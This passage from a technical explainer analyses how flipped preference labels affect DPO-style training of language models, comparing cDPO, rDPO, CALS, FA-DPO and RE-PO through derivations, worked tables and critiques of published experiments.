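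Even a perfect model couldn't identify every flipped label. Luo and colleagues consider one label on a pair whose true margin m is known, with a 50% prior chance that the label was flipped. The best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. Real flips are less common than 50%, so a label that contradicts the true margin is less likely to have been flipped than in this setup. If ε = 0.1 and the true margin is 2, Bayes' rule gives a 45% chance that such a label was flipped. In the other 55% of cases, the annotator really preferred the response that usually loses.

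## One flip rate for every pair: how it is chosen and where it fails

cDPO, rDPO and the noisy-likelihood loss all need a value for ε, and developers rarely know the flip rate of their data. Even the correct average would be one number for very different pairs. An annotator is more likely to slip when comparing two long proofs than when comparing a polite answer with an insult.

### What current software offers

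TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models on preferences and rewards, has a single argument for ε, "label_smoothing". According to the library's *DPO Trainer* page, this argument defaults to zero and the default loss is plain DPO. To use rDPO, a developer sets the loss type to "robust" and enters an assumed flip probability of at least 0 and below 0.5. The page gives 0.1 as a typical value, citing the rDPO paper, but that paper chose it on a single dialogue dataset, so there is little basis for using it on other data.

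In TRL, choosing "robust" and leaving the smoothing at zero gives plain DPO, because the two losses are identical at ε = 0. The smoothing argument is also used for EXO, a different preference-training method with a recommended value of 0.001, so a value that suits one loss type may not suit another. TRL's "sigmoid" loss is the ordinary DPO loss, not the noise-tolerant loss 1 − p, which is also called the sigmoid loss.

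In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the instructions for getting cDPO were to pass a label_smoothing value to the trainer. The current page describes the argument only for rDPO and EXO and doesn't mention cDPO, so anyone who wants cDPO should check how the installed version uses the value. PyTorch based its DPO loss on TRL's code, and smoothing is off by default in both.

TRL's list of losses doesn't include Dr. DPO, Hölder-DPO or ROPO. The library can weight pairs individually, but those weights depend on how probable the two responses are under the model being trained, not on how reliable the label is. TRL trains for three epochs by default, which is risky with noisy labels. In Liang and colleagues' experiments with 20% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate was lower after three epochs than after one.

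Published configurations seldom use smoothing. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* collects TRL settings for reproducing published methods. Of about 20 entries for DPO and its variants, only the one for rDPO sets label_smoothing, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. Its learning rate is 0.001, a thousand times TRL's default for DPO, so copying the whole entry for another model would be unwise. The entry for Tülu 3, a post-training recipe for open models, leaves smoothing at zero. These example settings suggest that most developers leave smoothing off, though they are only weak evidence of what laboratories do.

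### Choosing ε without clean labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, training models with several values and comparing them on held-out pairs. The held-out labels usually contain the same kind of errors as the training labels, so the measure used to compare the models matters a lot.

The ordinary DPO loss on noisy held-out labels is a bad measure for choosing ε because it is lowest when the model's probability equals the observed share q̃. With plenty of data, minimizing it therefore leads to ε = 0 whatever the true flip rate is. The rDPO loss can fall further below zero when ε is larger, so its values for different settings of ε are not comparable.

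The noisy-likelihood loss can't determine the flip rate either, at least for a flexible model. Suppose 74% of labels on a kind of pair favour response 1. Models with p = 0.74 and ε = 0, p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, and p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 all predict this share exactly, so they have the same held-out loss.

Accuracy works better. If flips are random, then

accuracy on recorded labels = ε + (1 − 2ε) × accuracy on unflipped labels

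so the model with the higher accuracy on noisy labels also has the higher accuracy on clean ones. TRL records this measure under the name "rewards/accuracies". The drawback is that flips shrink the differences. With 20% flips, a 2-point lead on clean labels becomes 1.2 points, while each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point with 2,000 held-out pairs.

Accuracy also depends only on which response the model ranks higher. With unlimited data, DPO, cDPO and rDPO rank the same response higher, so accuracy can't show how far the model should move from the reference policy. Comparing generated responses is a more direct test, though it takes more resources and depends on the judge.

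Another option is to pay for a small set of careful labels. Suppose two careful annotators label the same sample and disagree on a share D of the pairs, purely because some pairs are close. If the recorded labels disagree with a careful annotator on a share d, then d = ε + (1 − 2ε)D, and

ε = (d − D)/(1 − 2D)

If d is 30%, the estimate of ε is 30% when D is zero, 19% when D is 18% and 10% when D is 25%. Skipping the second careful annotator would mean guessing D, and the guess could easily change the estimate by a factor of two. With 500 pairs and D at 18%, sampling error alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

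The recorded labels also give an upper bound on ε. Under random flips at a single rate, q̃ can't be higher than 1 − ε. So if 95% of labels favour a coherent response over a garbled one, ε is at most 5%. Classification researchers call such clear cases anchor points. But annotators probably make fewer mistakes on clear cases, so the bound may be far too low for the rest of the dataset.

### What a wrong value does

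Here ε̂ is the flip rate the developer enters and ε is the true rate. The table gives each loss's fitted probability with unlimited labels when q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, which makes q̃ = 0.74.

| Entered value ε̂ | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | no finite solution |

The true flip rate is not a special setting for cDPO, because every positive setting moves the fitted probability further below 0.9. The probability changes gradually with the setting, so a poor choice does limited harm.

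In rDPO, setting the flip rate too low leaves part of the bias in place, while setting it too high makes the model overconfident and can leave the loss without a minimum. The loss has a minimum only if the overestimate is smaller than (1 − 2ε)(1 − q), which is 0.06 in this example but only 0.006 for a pair with q = 0.99. Even a slight overestimate therefore makes the margins of the clearest pairs grow without limit. The overcorrected classifier in the test by Wei and colleagues is an extreme case of this error.

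A developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore enter a low one. In the example, entering half the true rate still raises the fitted margin from 1.05 to 1.39, compared with a true margin of 2.20. The noisy-likelihood loss is safer when the rate is uncertain, because an overestimate can't make it fall without limit.

### Groups with different flip rates

Now suppose the entered value is right on average but the noise is uneven. The fitted probabilities follow from balancing the gradient weights. Under cDPO, a label for response 1 pushes p up with weight 1 − p − ε, and a label for response 2 pushes it down with weight p − ε. The first kind of label arrives with probability q̃ and the second with probability 1 − q̃, so training settles where

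q̃(1 − p − ε) = (1 − q̃)(p − ε)

which gives p = ε + (1 − 2ε)q̃. The same steps with rDPO's weights give the formula already used, p = (q̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

In this example, three groups of pairs have flip rates of 0, 40 and 60%, and all have a true preference probability of 0.9. The developer uses ε = 0.2, the average of the first two rates. The results below come from the formulas alone, not from a published experiment.

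| Flip rate in the group | Observed share q̃ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | no finite solution |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

An ideal method would give all three groups the same margin, 2.20. DPO fits the clean group correctly but gives the noisy group, with 40% flips, a margin of only 0.32. cDPO lowers the clean group's margin to 1.05 and the noisy group's to 0.19. rDPO raises the noisy group's margin to 0.55, a quarter of the ideal, but pushes the clean group's margin up without limit. The average flip rate is too high for the clean group and too low for the noisy one.

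In the group with 60% flips, all three losses train the model to prefer the worse response. Such a group could arise if most annotators miss the same confidently stated factual error, or if an attacker targets one topic. rDPO makes this worse by lowering the fitted probability from 0.42 to 0.37.

No other value of ε below one half would change the ordering. Subtracting ½ from each formula gives

cDPO: p − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(q̃ − ½)

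rDPO: p − ½ = (q̃ − ½)/(1 − 2ε)

Both multiply the distance from one half by a positive number, so a fitted probability can't cross one half.

The same result holds for any loss L that is lower at m than at −m for every positive margin m, as any sensible preference loss is. Changing the margin from −m to m changes the average loss by (2q̃ − 1)[L(m) − L(−m)]. This is negative whenever most labels favour response 1, so a margin of m then gives a lower average loss than −m. The argument covers IPO, the noisy-likelihood loss, the sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO. A uniform loss can change how strongly the model follows the majority of the labels on a pair, but not which response that majority favours.

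Entering ε = 0.6 in the rDPO formula would recover 0.9 for the third group, but it would also reverse the clean group's preference, driving its fitted probability towards zero. With the correct rate for each group, the same formula gives 0.9 in all three, which is the main appeal of estimating noise pair by pair.

### Finite data and shared parameters

The calculation above assumes that each pair has unlimited labels and a margin that can be adjusted independently. In practice, each pair usually has one label and all pairs share one model's parameters, so a uniform loss change can alter rankings.

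For example, suppose that 95% of labels favour the correct answer in comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer, and 70% favour the shorter answer in comparisons between a short and a long one. DPO fits margins of 2.94 for correctness and 0.85 for brevity. Now take a new pair in which one answer is correct and the other is incorrect but shorter, by three times the usual difference in length. If the margins add up, the correct answer scores higher under DPO by 2.94 − 3 × 0.85, or about 0.4. cDPO with ε = 0.2 reduces the two margins to 1.21 and 0.49, so the incorrect answer scores higher by about 0.26.

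The reversal happens because smoothing shrinks strong preferences proportionately more than weak ones. rDPO instead enlarges strong preferences proportionately more, so with ε = 0.04 it widens the correct answer's lead to about 1.7. Which method is better depends on whether the strong preferences in the data are the trustworthy ones.

Shared parameters can also help the model order pairs correctly in a badly labelled group. Suppose the group with 60% flips makes up a fifth of the data and the clean group the rest. If the model can't distinguish the two, it fits their pooled share, 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.80, and orders every pair correctly. A model that can tell them apart learns the wrong order for the badly labelled fifth, so greater capacity can make the ordering worse when errors cluster on a recognisable topic.

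With limited data, the loss also affects which wrong labels a network memorises and how quickly. This probably explains why the sigmoid loss beat the logistic loss in Nishimori and colleagues' digit-comparison test, even though both would produce the same ordering with unlimited data.

### The best smoothing for a single pair

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, asked how much smoothing is best when training has only one label, rather than the many labels considered so far.

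They assume that response 1 is preferred with true probability q and that labels are drawn with this probability, without extra flips. The ideal gradient uses q as the target for response 1. In training, only one label is available, so the target is 1 − α if the label favours response 1 and α if it doesn't, where α is the smoothing share. With no smoothing, the gradient equals the ideal gradient on average but varies as much as the labels do. At α = 0.5, the gradient is the same whatever the label, so it has no variance but also contains no information from the label.

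For squared error, the best compromise is

α = 2q(1 − q)

The quantity 2q(1 − q) is the chance that two annotators who follow q will disagree about the pair. It is 0.02 at q = 0.99, 0.18 at q = 0.9 and 0.48 at q = 0.6. Clear pairs need almost no smoothing, and for near ties the label should count for very little.

The best share depends on how you measure error. If the aim is to make the gradient exactly right as often as possible, Huang and colleagues find that the best share is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is 0.1 at q = 0.9 and 0.4 at q = 0.6. For every distance measure they consider, the best share lies between this value and one half, and it grows as the pair gets closer to a tie.

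Their formula also makes it possible to calculate what a single setting costs. The squared error in the gradient weight is

(α − 2q(1 − q))² + q(1 − q)(2q − 1)²

In a dataset where half the pairs have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.6, the average error is 0.165 without smoothing, 0.056 with the best single share (0.33) and 0.034 when each pair has its own share. The single share therefore achieves about 83% of the possible reduction. However, for a pair with q = 0.99, the same share raises the error from 0.010 to 0.106.

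### From one label to many

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is hard to extend to larger batches. The difficulty matters, because averaging over many similar pairs reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. An idealised case shows the effect. Suppose a group contains n interchangeable pairs with one label each, and labels flip at a rate ε. The share that minimises the squared error of their average gradient satisfies

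1 − 2α = (q − ½)(q̃ − ½) / [(q̃ − ½)² + q̃(1 − q̃)/n]

At n = 1 and ε = 0, this reduces to 2q(1 − q). The table gives the best share for other cases. A negative share means a correction in the direction of rDPO.

| Number of similar pairs | q = 0.9, no flips | q = 0.9, 20% flips | q = 0.6, no flips | q = 0.6, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
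| 10 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.003 | −0.31 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Unlimited | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

This partly reconciles cDPO and rDPO, which adjust for flips in opposite directions. Flips justify more smoothing on an isolated pair, because they make its label less informative. With unlimited data, they justify negative smoothing, and the best smoothing share is exactly the rDPO correction. At 20% flips, the best share changes from positive to negative after about 5 similar pairs when q = 0.9 and after about 100 when q = 0.6.

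So even if every pair had the same true flip rate, the best rate to use in the loss would still depend on how clear the pair is and how many others resemble it. A preference dataset contains both common and unusual requests, so a single value will be wrong for some of them. The calculation ignores how training on one pair affects what the model learns about similar pairs, and real datasets don't divide into distinct groups, so the numbers are only a guide to the direction of the effect.

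Yang Liu (2021) reached a similar conclusion about classification with instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label varies between examples. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, he studied networks large enough to memorise their training labels and found that the harm from a wrong label depends on how often the example appears. He also found that standard remedies, including loss correction and label smoothing, tend to help with frequent examples but often fail with rare ones.

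Errors in rare examples are hard to correct because there are few other labels to outvote them. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and careful annotators would agree on every pair. A single label is then wrong 20% of the time, a majority of 3 labels 10% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 1% of the time. rDPO amplifies whatever the majority supports, so it strengthens far more errors among one-off requests than among common ones.

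### Confidence-aware label smoothing

The formula 2q(1 − q) can't be used directly because q is unknown for a pair with a single label. To get around this, Huang and colleagues propose Confidence Aware Label Smoothing (CALS), which replaces the fixed ε in cDPO with a value that depends on the model's current confidence.

CALS sorts pairs into bins by how far the model's probability is from one half. It smooths every pair in a bin by the share of recorded labels there that have so far contradicted the response the model ranks higher. If the model has been about 80% confident on 1,000 pairs and the labels contradicted it on 250 of them, the smoothing share for that bin is about 0.25. Each bin's share starts at a chosen prior value and moves towards the observed share as pairs accumulate. The method needs no extra passes through the model, because training already computes the probabilities.

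The prior is important early in training, when every pair has p = 0.5 and an untrained preference model contradicts about half of the labels. A smoothing share of one half would cut the gradient weight to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the model would barely learn. Huang and colleagues found it helpful to give the prior more weight in the bins near one half, but they give a different reason: those bins fill up fastest and would otherwise change faster than the rest.

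Huang and colleagues also work out the fitted probability that training should converge to if the shares in the bins are accurate and labels are unlimited. For q above one half, it is 1 − 2q(1 − q), the chance that two annotators agree. The next table compares this with ordinary smoothing.

| True probability q | cDPO, ε = 0.2 | CALS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

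CALS leaves clear preferences mostly unchanged and treats weak ones almost as ties. This is more sensible than penalizing all of them equally, as cDPO does, and should reduce reversals like the one in which smoothing made a short, incorrect answer beat a correct one.

But CALS does little about flipped labels. Two pairs on which the model is equally confident get the same smoothing, even if one label agrees with the model and the other contradicts it. In a bin where labels contradict the model 5% of the time, a contradicting label with p = 0.05 keeps a gradient weight of 0.90, more than it would have under cDPO with ε = 0.1. CALS also cannot correct a group in which most labels are wrong. With an observed share of 0.42, it settles at 0.49, still on the wrong side of 0.5.

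Repeated passes through the data create another problem. The method counts how many labels the model contradicts. On the first pass, the model hasn't yet seen the labels being counted, so the count is a fair test of its confidence. On later passes, the model may have memorised some labels and will then contradict fewer of them, so the smoothing will weaken just when overfitting makes it most useful. The experiments used one epoch for the smaller language model and two for the larger one.

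Huang and colleagues first tested the theory with logistic regression on artificial data, using 20 to 500 parameters and 50 to 1,000 training examples so that data was scarce relative to the size of the model. They compared no smoothing with two ways of setting each example's smoothing share from its true probability q. Using the smaller of q and 1 − q gave the lowest average loss on new data, while 2q(1 − q) gave results that varied less between runs. This supports smoothing according to confidence when the confidence is known exactly. The test didn't include a single smoothing share for all examples, so it can't show how much setting the share separately for each example helped.

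They then used CALS to train Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B on preference pairs from UltraFeedback and Orca. The baseline was DPO with a fixed smoothing share, and CALS started from that same share. GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM each compared responses from the two methods, and both favoured CALS for both models. On Zephyr-7B, CALS stayed ahead at three different starting values, and its results varied little between them. If that finding holds elsewhere, CALS would spare developers the search for ε.

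The evidence is encouraging but limited. The comparison used no artificially flipped labels, so it doesn't measure robustness to a known amount of noise. Huang and colleagues don't report repeating the language model training runs, so chance could explain some of the lead. ArmoRM scored the responses on an UltraFeedback quality scale, which is roughly the standard behind many of the training labels. Huang and colleagues also warn that CALS relies on accurate confidence estimates, which are hard to get when data is sparse or of low quality.

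### The case for a single setting

That warning applies to any method that treats some pairs differently from others, and it is the best argument for keeping one ε. A uniform loss has one extra parameter and no noise estimator that can go wrong. Developers can try four or five values, compare the results and know what the training did.

The labels alone don't contain enough information to estimate the noise on each pair. Suppose 58% of many labels on a pair favour response 1. This could be a strong preference (q = 0.9) with 40% flips, a weaker one (q = 0.6) with 10% flips, or q = 0.58 with no flips. All three fit the labels equally well, but each requires a different correction. A single label provides even less information. A pair-specific method therefore needs another source of information, such as the text of the responses, a second model or the pattern across similar pairs, and errors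 in that source carry over into its noise estimates.

A uniform loss can't overturn a majority, which also helps when most labels are right. Given enough data, no ε below one half will then make the model prefer the worse response. A method that gives each pair its own flip probability, as *When Human Preferences Flip* does, lacks this protection if it can assign a probability above one half to a correct label.

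How much this matters depends on how common flips are. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the correct ones. Out of 100 pairs, it flags 8 wrong labels and 9 correct ones. Reversing all 17 raises the number of wrong labels from 10 to 11. Dropping them is safer because it leaves only 2 wrong labels among 83 pairs, but it also discards 9 correctly labeled pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, the same detector would flag 16 wrong labels and 8 correct ones, and reversing them would reduce the number of wrong labels from 20 to 12.

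## Estimating a flip probability for each pair

Reversing suspicious labels does harm when too many of them are correct. A softer approach gives each pair its own flip probability, which the loss uses to set how much the label counts. Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predicts this probability from the text of the pair. RE-PO estimates it from the record of the annotator who supplied the label.

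### A separate ε for every pair

FA-DPO uses the noisy-likelihood loss, but with a flip probability εᵢ that belongs to pair i:

Lᵢ = −log[εᵢ + (1 − 2εᵢ)pᵢ]

The gradient weight has the same formula as before, with εᵢ in place of ε. The table shows what happens when εᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1.

| Flip probability of the pair | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 |
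|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.04 | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.95 |

At ε = 0.5, both labels are equally likely whatever the true preference, so the pair has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the weight is negative, and training lowers the probability of the recorded label. A label with a 90% chance of being flipped has the same effect as the opposite label with a 10% chance. At ε = 1, the loss is plain DPO on the reversed label.

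A loss with a single ε can only change the sign for every pair at once, but a separate ε for each pair can correct the earlier group with 60% flips without reversing the clean group.

*When Human Preferences Flip* describes pairs with ε = 0.5 as ambiguous, low-margin samples that the loss filters out. This description confuses near ties with flips. One response in such a pair may be obviously better, but the label gives no information about which one.

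### How FA-DPO learns the flip probabilities

A logistic regression on six features of the pair produces εᵢ. The features are the average and the absolute difference, across the two responses, of three quantities:

- length, because long responses are more work for an annotator to compare
- log-probability under the model in training, which stands in for perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model
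- implicit reward, β times the log-ratio to the reference policy, so that the absolute difference is the size of the margin

As printed, the perplexity features use the log-probability of the whole response without dividing by its length, so they also carry information about length.

Swapping the two responses leaves all six features unchanged, so the flip model's inputs don't indicate which response the annotator chose. The model can learn that labels on long pairs are unreliable, but whether a particular label looks wrong depends on p, which comes from the language model.

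The flip model has no examples of known flips to learn from, so it is trained on the same loss as the language model. With p held fixed, a larger ε lowers the loss on labels the language model disagrees with and raises it on labels it agrees with. Suppose the language model gives the better response a probability of q = 0.9 on some kind of pair, and ε is currently 0.1. A contradicting label then pushes ε up about 4.6 times as hard as an agreeing label pushes it down. The pushes balance when 18% of labels contradict the language model, which is the share that q = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 predict. If 26% contradict it, ε rises to 0.2.

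Both pushes are zero at p = 0.5, where every pair starts, so the flip model can't learn from an untrained policy. FA-DPO therefore begins with a warm-up using plain DPO. After that, it alternates between the two models, updating the flip model for some batches with the language model fixed, then updating the language model with the flip model fixed. As with negative label smoothing, the warm-up relies on networks learning general patterns first.

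The warm-up could also last too long. With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, plain DPO eventually fits p = 0.74. The model then predicts that 26% of labels will contradict its preference, which matches the data, so the best estimate of ε is zero. FA-DPO needs to end the warm-up after the language model has learned the general preferences and before it has fit the label errors.

The ablation confirms that some warm-up matters, though it only compares having a warm-up with having none. With 20% flips on HH_Golden, accuracy was between 96.8 and 98.6% with the warm-up and between 77.0 and 85.0% without it, depending on how many batches each model trained for before switching. Increasing the language model's turns from 20 to 50 batches, while keeping the flip model's at 20, raised the win rate from 70.0 to 82.9% with a warm-up but lowered it from 57.4 to 53.2% without one.

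### Why a label can't reveal its own flip probability

Suppose the only label on a pair favours response 2. The pair could be a near tie, with q = 0.55 for response 1 and no flips, or response 1 could be clearly better, with q = 0.95 and a flip probability of 0.44. The chance of a label for response 2 is 45% in both cases, so we can't tell from the label which is more likely. More labels on the pair wouldn't help, as in the earlier example of a 58% share. Yet the right margin is 0.2 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

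FA-DPO avoids this problem by restricting ε. The flip probability must be a simple function of six features, while the preference probability comes from a language model that can generalize across prompts. If the model learns from short pairs that accurate answers win, but the labels on long pairs often favour inaccurate ones, the simplest explanation is that many labels on long pairs were flipped. This inference is reasonable but could be wrong, because the labels could look the same if people really did want something different from long answers.

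The estimate also depends on how well calibrated the language model is. If a group of pairs has q = 0.6 and no flips, but the model overconfidently gives the better response a probability of p = 0.9, then 10% of labels should contradict the model. In fact 40% do, and ε = 0.375 accounts for the gap exactly, so the method treats ordinary disagreement over near ties as flips. With this ε, p = 0.9 matches the label frequencies, and the loss no longer corrects the overconfidence.

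Replacing every p with 1 − p and every ε with 1 − ε leaves the loss unchanged, which creates a further ambiguity across the whole dataset. A flip model that uses only length features can represent this mirrored solution by reversing the signs of its parameters. One solution treats most labels as correct and the other treats most as wrong, but both fit the data equally well. Starting with plain DPO resolves the ambiguity by assuming that most labels are right.

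*When Human Preferences Flip* contains two theorems, each of which assumes something the other would have to establish. The consistency theorem states that minimising the FA-DPO loss on the noisy data distribution gives the same solution as minimising the DPO loss on the clean one. This requires the correct flip probability εᵢ for every pair, and no εᵢ may equal 0.5. The proof inverts a two-by-two matrix that represents the flip, and the matrix has no inverse at 0.5 because its determinant, 1 − 2ε, is zero.

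The other theorem shows that gradient descent brings the flip model's parameters to the correct values at a geometric rate, provided that the language model already gives the true preference probabilities. The proof also requires that no preference is too close to an exact tie and that the features vary enough to separate their effects. Neither theorem covers the actual procedure, in which both models start out wrong and each is trained using the other's estimates.

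### Results with content-dependent flips

The main experiments used UltraFeedback. The researchers removed pairs whose two responses had similar scores, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. This makes the data cleaner, but it also removes the near ties that are hardest to tell apart from flipped pairs.

They then created the noise with a second, randomly initialised logistic model that used the same kinds of features. They adjusted it until the desired share of pairs scored above 0.8, then flipped those pairs. They gave FA-DPO's own flip model only the length features, to imitate the mismatch between an estimator and real annotation errors. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs that the trained model orders correctly, and the win rate compares the trained model with the model before preference training. The table gives the results with 40% of pairs flipped.

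| Method | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B win rate | Mistral-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B win rate | Pythia-1B accuracy | Pythia-1B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.0 | 56.1 | 62.1 | 35.4 | 51.9 | 64.4 |
| cDPO | 65.7 | 56.1 | 63.2 | 34.6 | 53.9 | 67.1 |
| rDPO | 64.0 | 55.9 | 63.1 | 36.7 | 47.7 | 57.8 |
| ROPO | 66.6 | 50.3 | 64.4 | 36.4 | 54.1 | 67.3 |
| FA-DPO | 78.9 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 59.0 | 70.8 | 69.8 |

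FA-DPO is much more accurate than the other methods on all three models. On the two larger models, cDPO and rDPO stay within about a point of DPO. This is expected when most labels in a recognisable part of the data are wrong, because no uniform loss can reverse the preference that most labels support. On Pythia-1B, rDPO falls below 50%, which is consistent with its tendency to amplify that preference.

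On Pythia-1B, FA-DPO beats cDPO by 17 points in accuracy but by less than 3 in win rate. With 1,000 prompts per method, the win-rate difference has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone, so it could be due to chance. DPO's win rate on this model also drops to 56.4% with 20% of preferences flipped but rises to 64.7% with 30% flipped, so win rate is a poor measure of how much damage the flips did.

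The effect was largest on HH_Golden, where flipping 10% of the labels by the same kind of rule cut the win rate of DPO on Pythia-1B from 87.0% to 34.1%, while FA-DPO reached 88.9%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with random flips, adding 10 percentage points of noise at low noise levels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The models and data differ, but the contrast suggests that concentrated errors do far more harm than scattered ones.

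With 40% of the preferences in HH_Golden flipped, FA-DPO had an accuracy of 98.8%, while every other method scored between 57 and 62%. A model would score about 60% if it ordered the clean pairs almost perfectly and all the pairs in the flipped region backwards. The other methods therefore seem to have learned the flipping rule along with the preferences.

The simulation suits FA-DPO in two ways. First, it flipped every pair above the threshold and none below it, so the flip probability in practice was 0 or 1. A perfect detector could fully restore the original dataset, which is impossible when flips are random. This helps explain why FA-DPO's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was the same at 40% flips as at 20%.

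The simulated flips also followed a logistic rule, the kind FA-DPO fits. Restricting the estimator to length features was meant to make its task harder, but it seems to have made little difference. In the example plotted in *When Human Preferences Flip*, the predicted flip probabilities have a correlation of 0.935 with the actual ones and 0.951 with average response length. An estimator given length features will do well when length mostly determines the flips. Real annotators also miss factual errors and misread prompts, and six summary features would probably capture those mistakes less well.

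The run without added flips comes closest to a test on real noise. In that run, the accuracy of Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback was 73.1% with FA-DPO, 70.8% with ROPO and 68.2% with DPO. The win rate was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO. Modelling the noise already in the dataset improved the model's ordering of responses without improving the responses it wrote.

### RE-PO: estimating the reliability of annotators

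Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, tie the flip probability to the annotator instead of the text. They assume that all annotators are reporting a single collective preference, with more or less error. Annotator k's label matches that preference with probability η_k, so the flip probability is 1 − η_k on every pair annotator k judges. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 with the method renamed RE-PO.

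RE-PO uses expectation-maximisation, a method for fitting models with hidden variables, which here are whether each label is correct. It alternates between two steps. The first calculates w, the probability that a recorded label is correct, using the Bayes' rule formula given for the noisy-likelihood loss with ε = 1 − η. The second trains the language model with w as a soft label and sets each annotator's η to the average w of that annotator's labels. Computing this average over the whole dataset would be slow, so RE-PO instead moves η a tenth of the way towards the average for the current batch.

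Suppose an annotator flips 20% of labels, every pair has q = 0.9, and the model predicts this probability correctly. RE-PO starts with η = 0.9. The 74% of labels that favour the better response get w = 0.99 and the others get 0.5, for an average of 0.86. Repeating the calculation with η = 0.86 gives 0.83, then 0.82, and the estimate eventually converges to the true reliability, 0.80. Cao and colleagues prove that it converges to the true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, as long as the model is perfectly calibrated, data is unlimited and the annotator's pairs are not all exact ties.

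The RE-PO paper tests its estimates by adding noise at controlled rates to copies of UltraFeedback and training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. RE-PO's estimates of annotator reliability closely followed the reliabilities measured against GPT-4o's labels, both with one simulated annotator and with two.

As with the noisy-likelihood loss, the gradient weight of a pair is w − p. If an annotator is right more than half the time, w is always larger than p, so training still pushes towards the suspicious label, only less than DPO would. Cao and colleagues write that training reverses towards the true preference when w approaches zero, but the formula supports this only for annotators with η below one half.

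RE-PO can also wrap other losses. It turns any preference loss into a probability by applying σ to the loss of the reversed label minus the loss of the recorded one. For DPO this gives p = σ(m), and for IPO it gives σ(2h/β), where h is the log-ratio difference. At β = 0.1, a pair that has reached IPO's target of h = 5 gets a probability of σ(100), which is practically 1, so RE-PO would treat the opposite label as certainly wrong. The ICLR abstract of *RE-PO* claims exact probabilistic equivalence only for likelihood-style losses, which do not include IPO.

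### RE-PO with and without annotator identities

In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on data derived from UltraFeedback. This data doesn't record who labelled what, so they treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. With a single η, RE-PO on top of DPO is the noisy-likelihood loss with an ε that adjusts during training. That loss is uniform, so the results are stronger evidence for it than for estimating noise pair by pair.

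They defend the simplification by noting that a pool of annotators behaves like one annotator with the pool's average reliability. This is true on average, but the simplification removes the method's appeal, which is that it can weight labels by each annotator's reliability. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and another 55%, a label from the first carries 81 times as much information on a close pair, yet a shared η of 0.75 treats the two labels alike.

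Still, RE-PO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that compares a model's responses with reference outputs. Adjusted for response length, the rate rose from 28.5 to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8 to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with four preference losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO) on both models and three measures, and it beat the original loss in all 24 comparisons.

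The 7-point gain on Mistral-7B, from a run with a starting η of 0.9, is probably a best case. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave win rates of about 31%, 2 or 3 points above DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, those three settings scored between 11.8 and 12.4%, no better than DPO's 12.4%. In theory the starting value shouldn't matter, because every start leads to the same reliability. Either one epoch was too short for the estimate to settle, or results vary by several points from run to run.

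A better test of the idea uses MultiPref, where 227 identified annotators supplied the labels. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 30.2% to 32.9% for Mistral-7B and from 36.3% to 40.4% for Llama-3-8B. These comparisons are with plain DPO, so they don't separate the benefit of knowing the annotators from that of the noisy-likelihood loss.

Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of annotators who scored much lower. The tail persisted for every starting value, which suggests that it reflects something in the data. The main group, however, moved with the starting value. Its high reliability is also surprising, because annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs. The model may have fitted the disagreements as near ties. Training on the labels may also have moved the model's predictions towards them, which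 raises w and pushes η towards 1 whether or not the labels are correct.

Cao and colleagues also give examples of labels that RE-PO rated as probably wrong. One prompt asked for a topic category as a single number. The preferred response gave the right number and then continued with a series of invented extra questions, while the rejected response gave the same number and a one-line explanation. RE-PO gave this label about a 4% probability of being correct. The label does look like a plain mistake, and one can catch such mistakes without taking a view on whose preferences should count.

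### When a minority preference looks like an error

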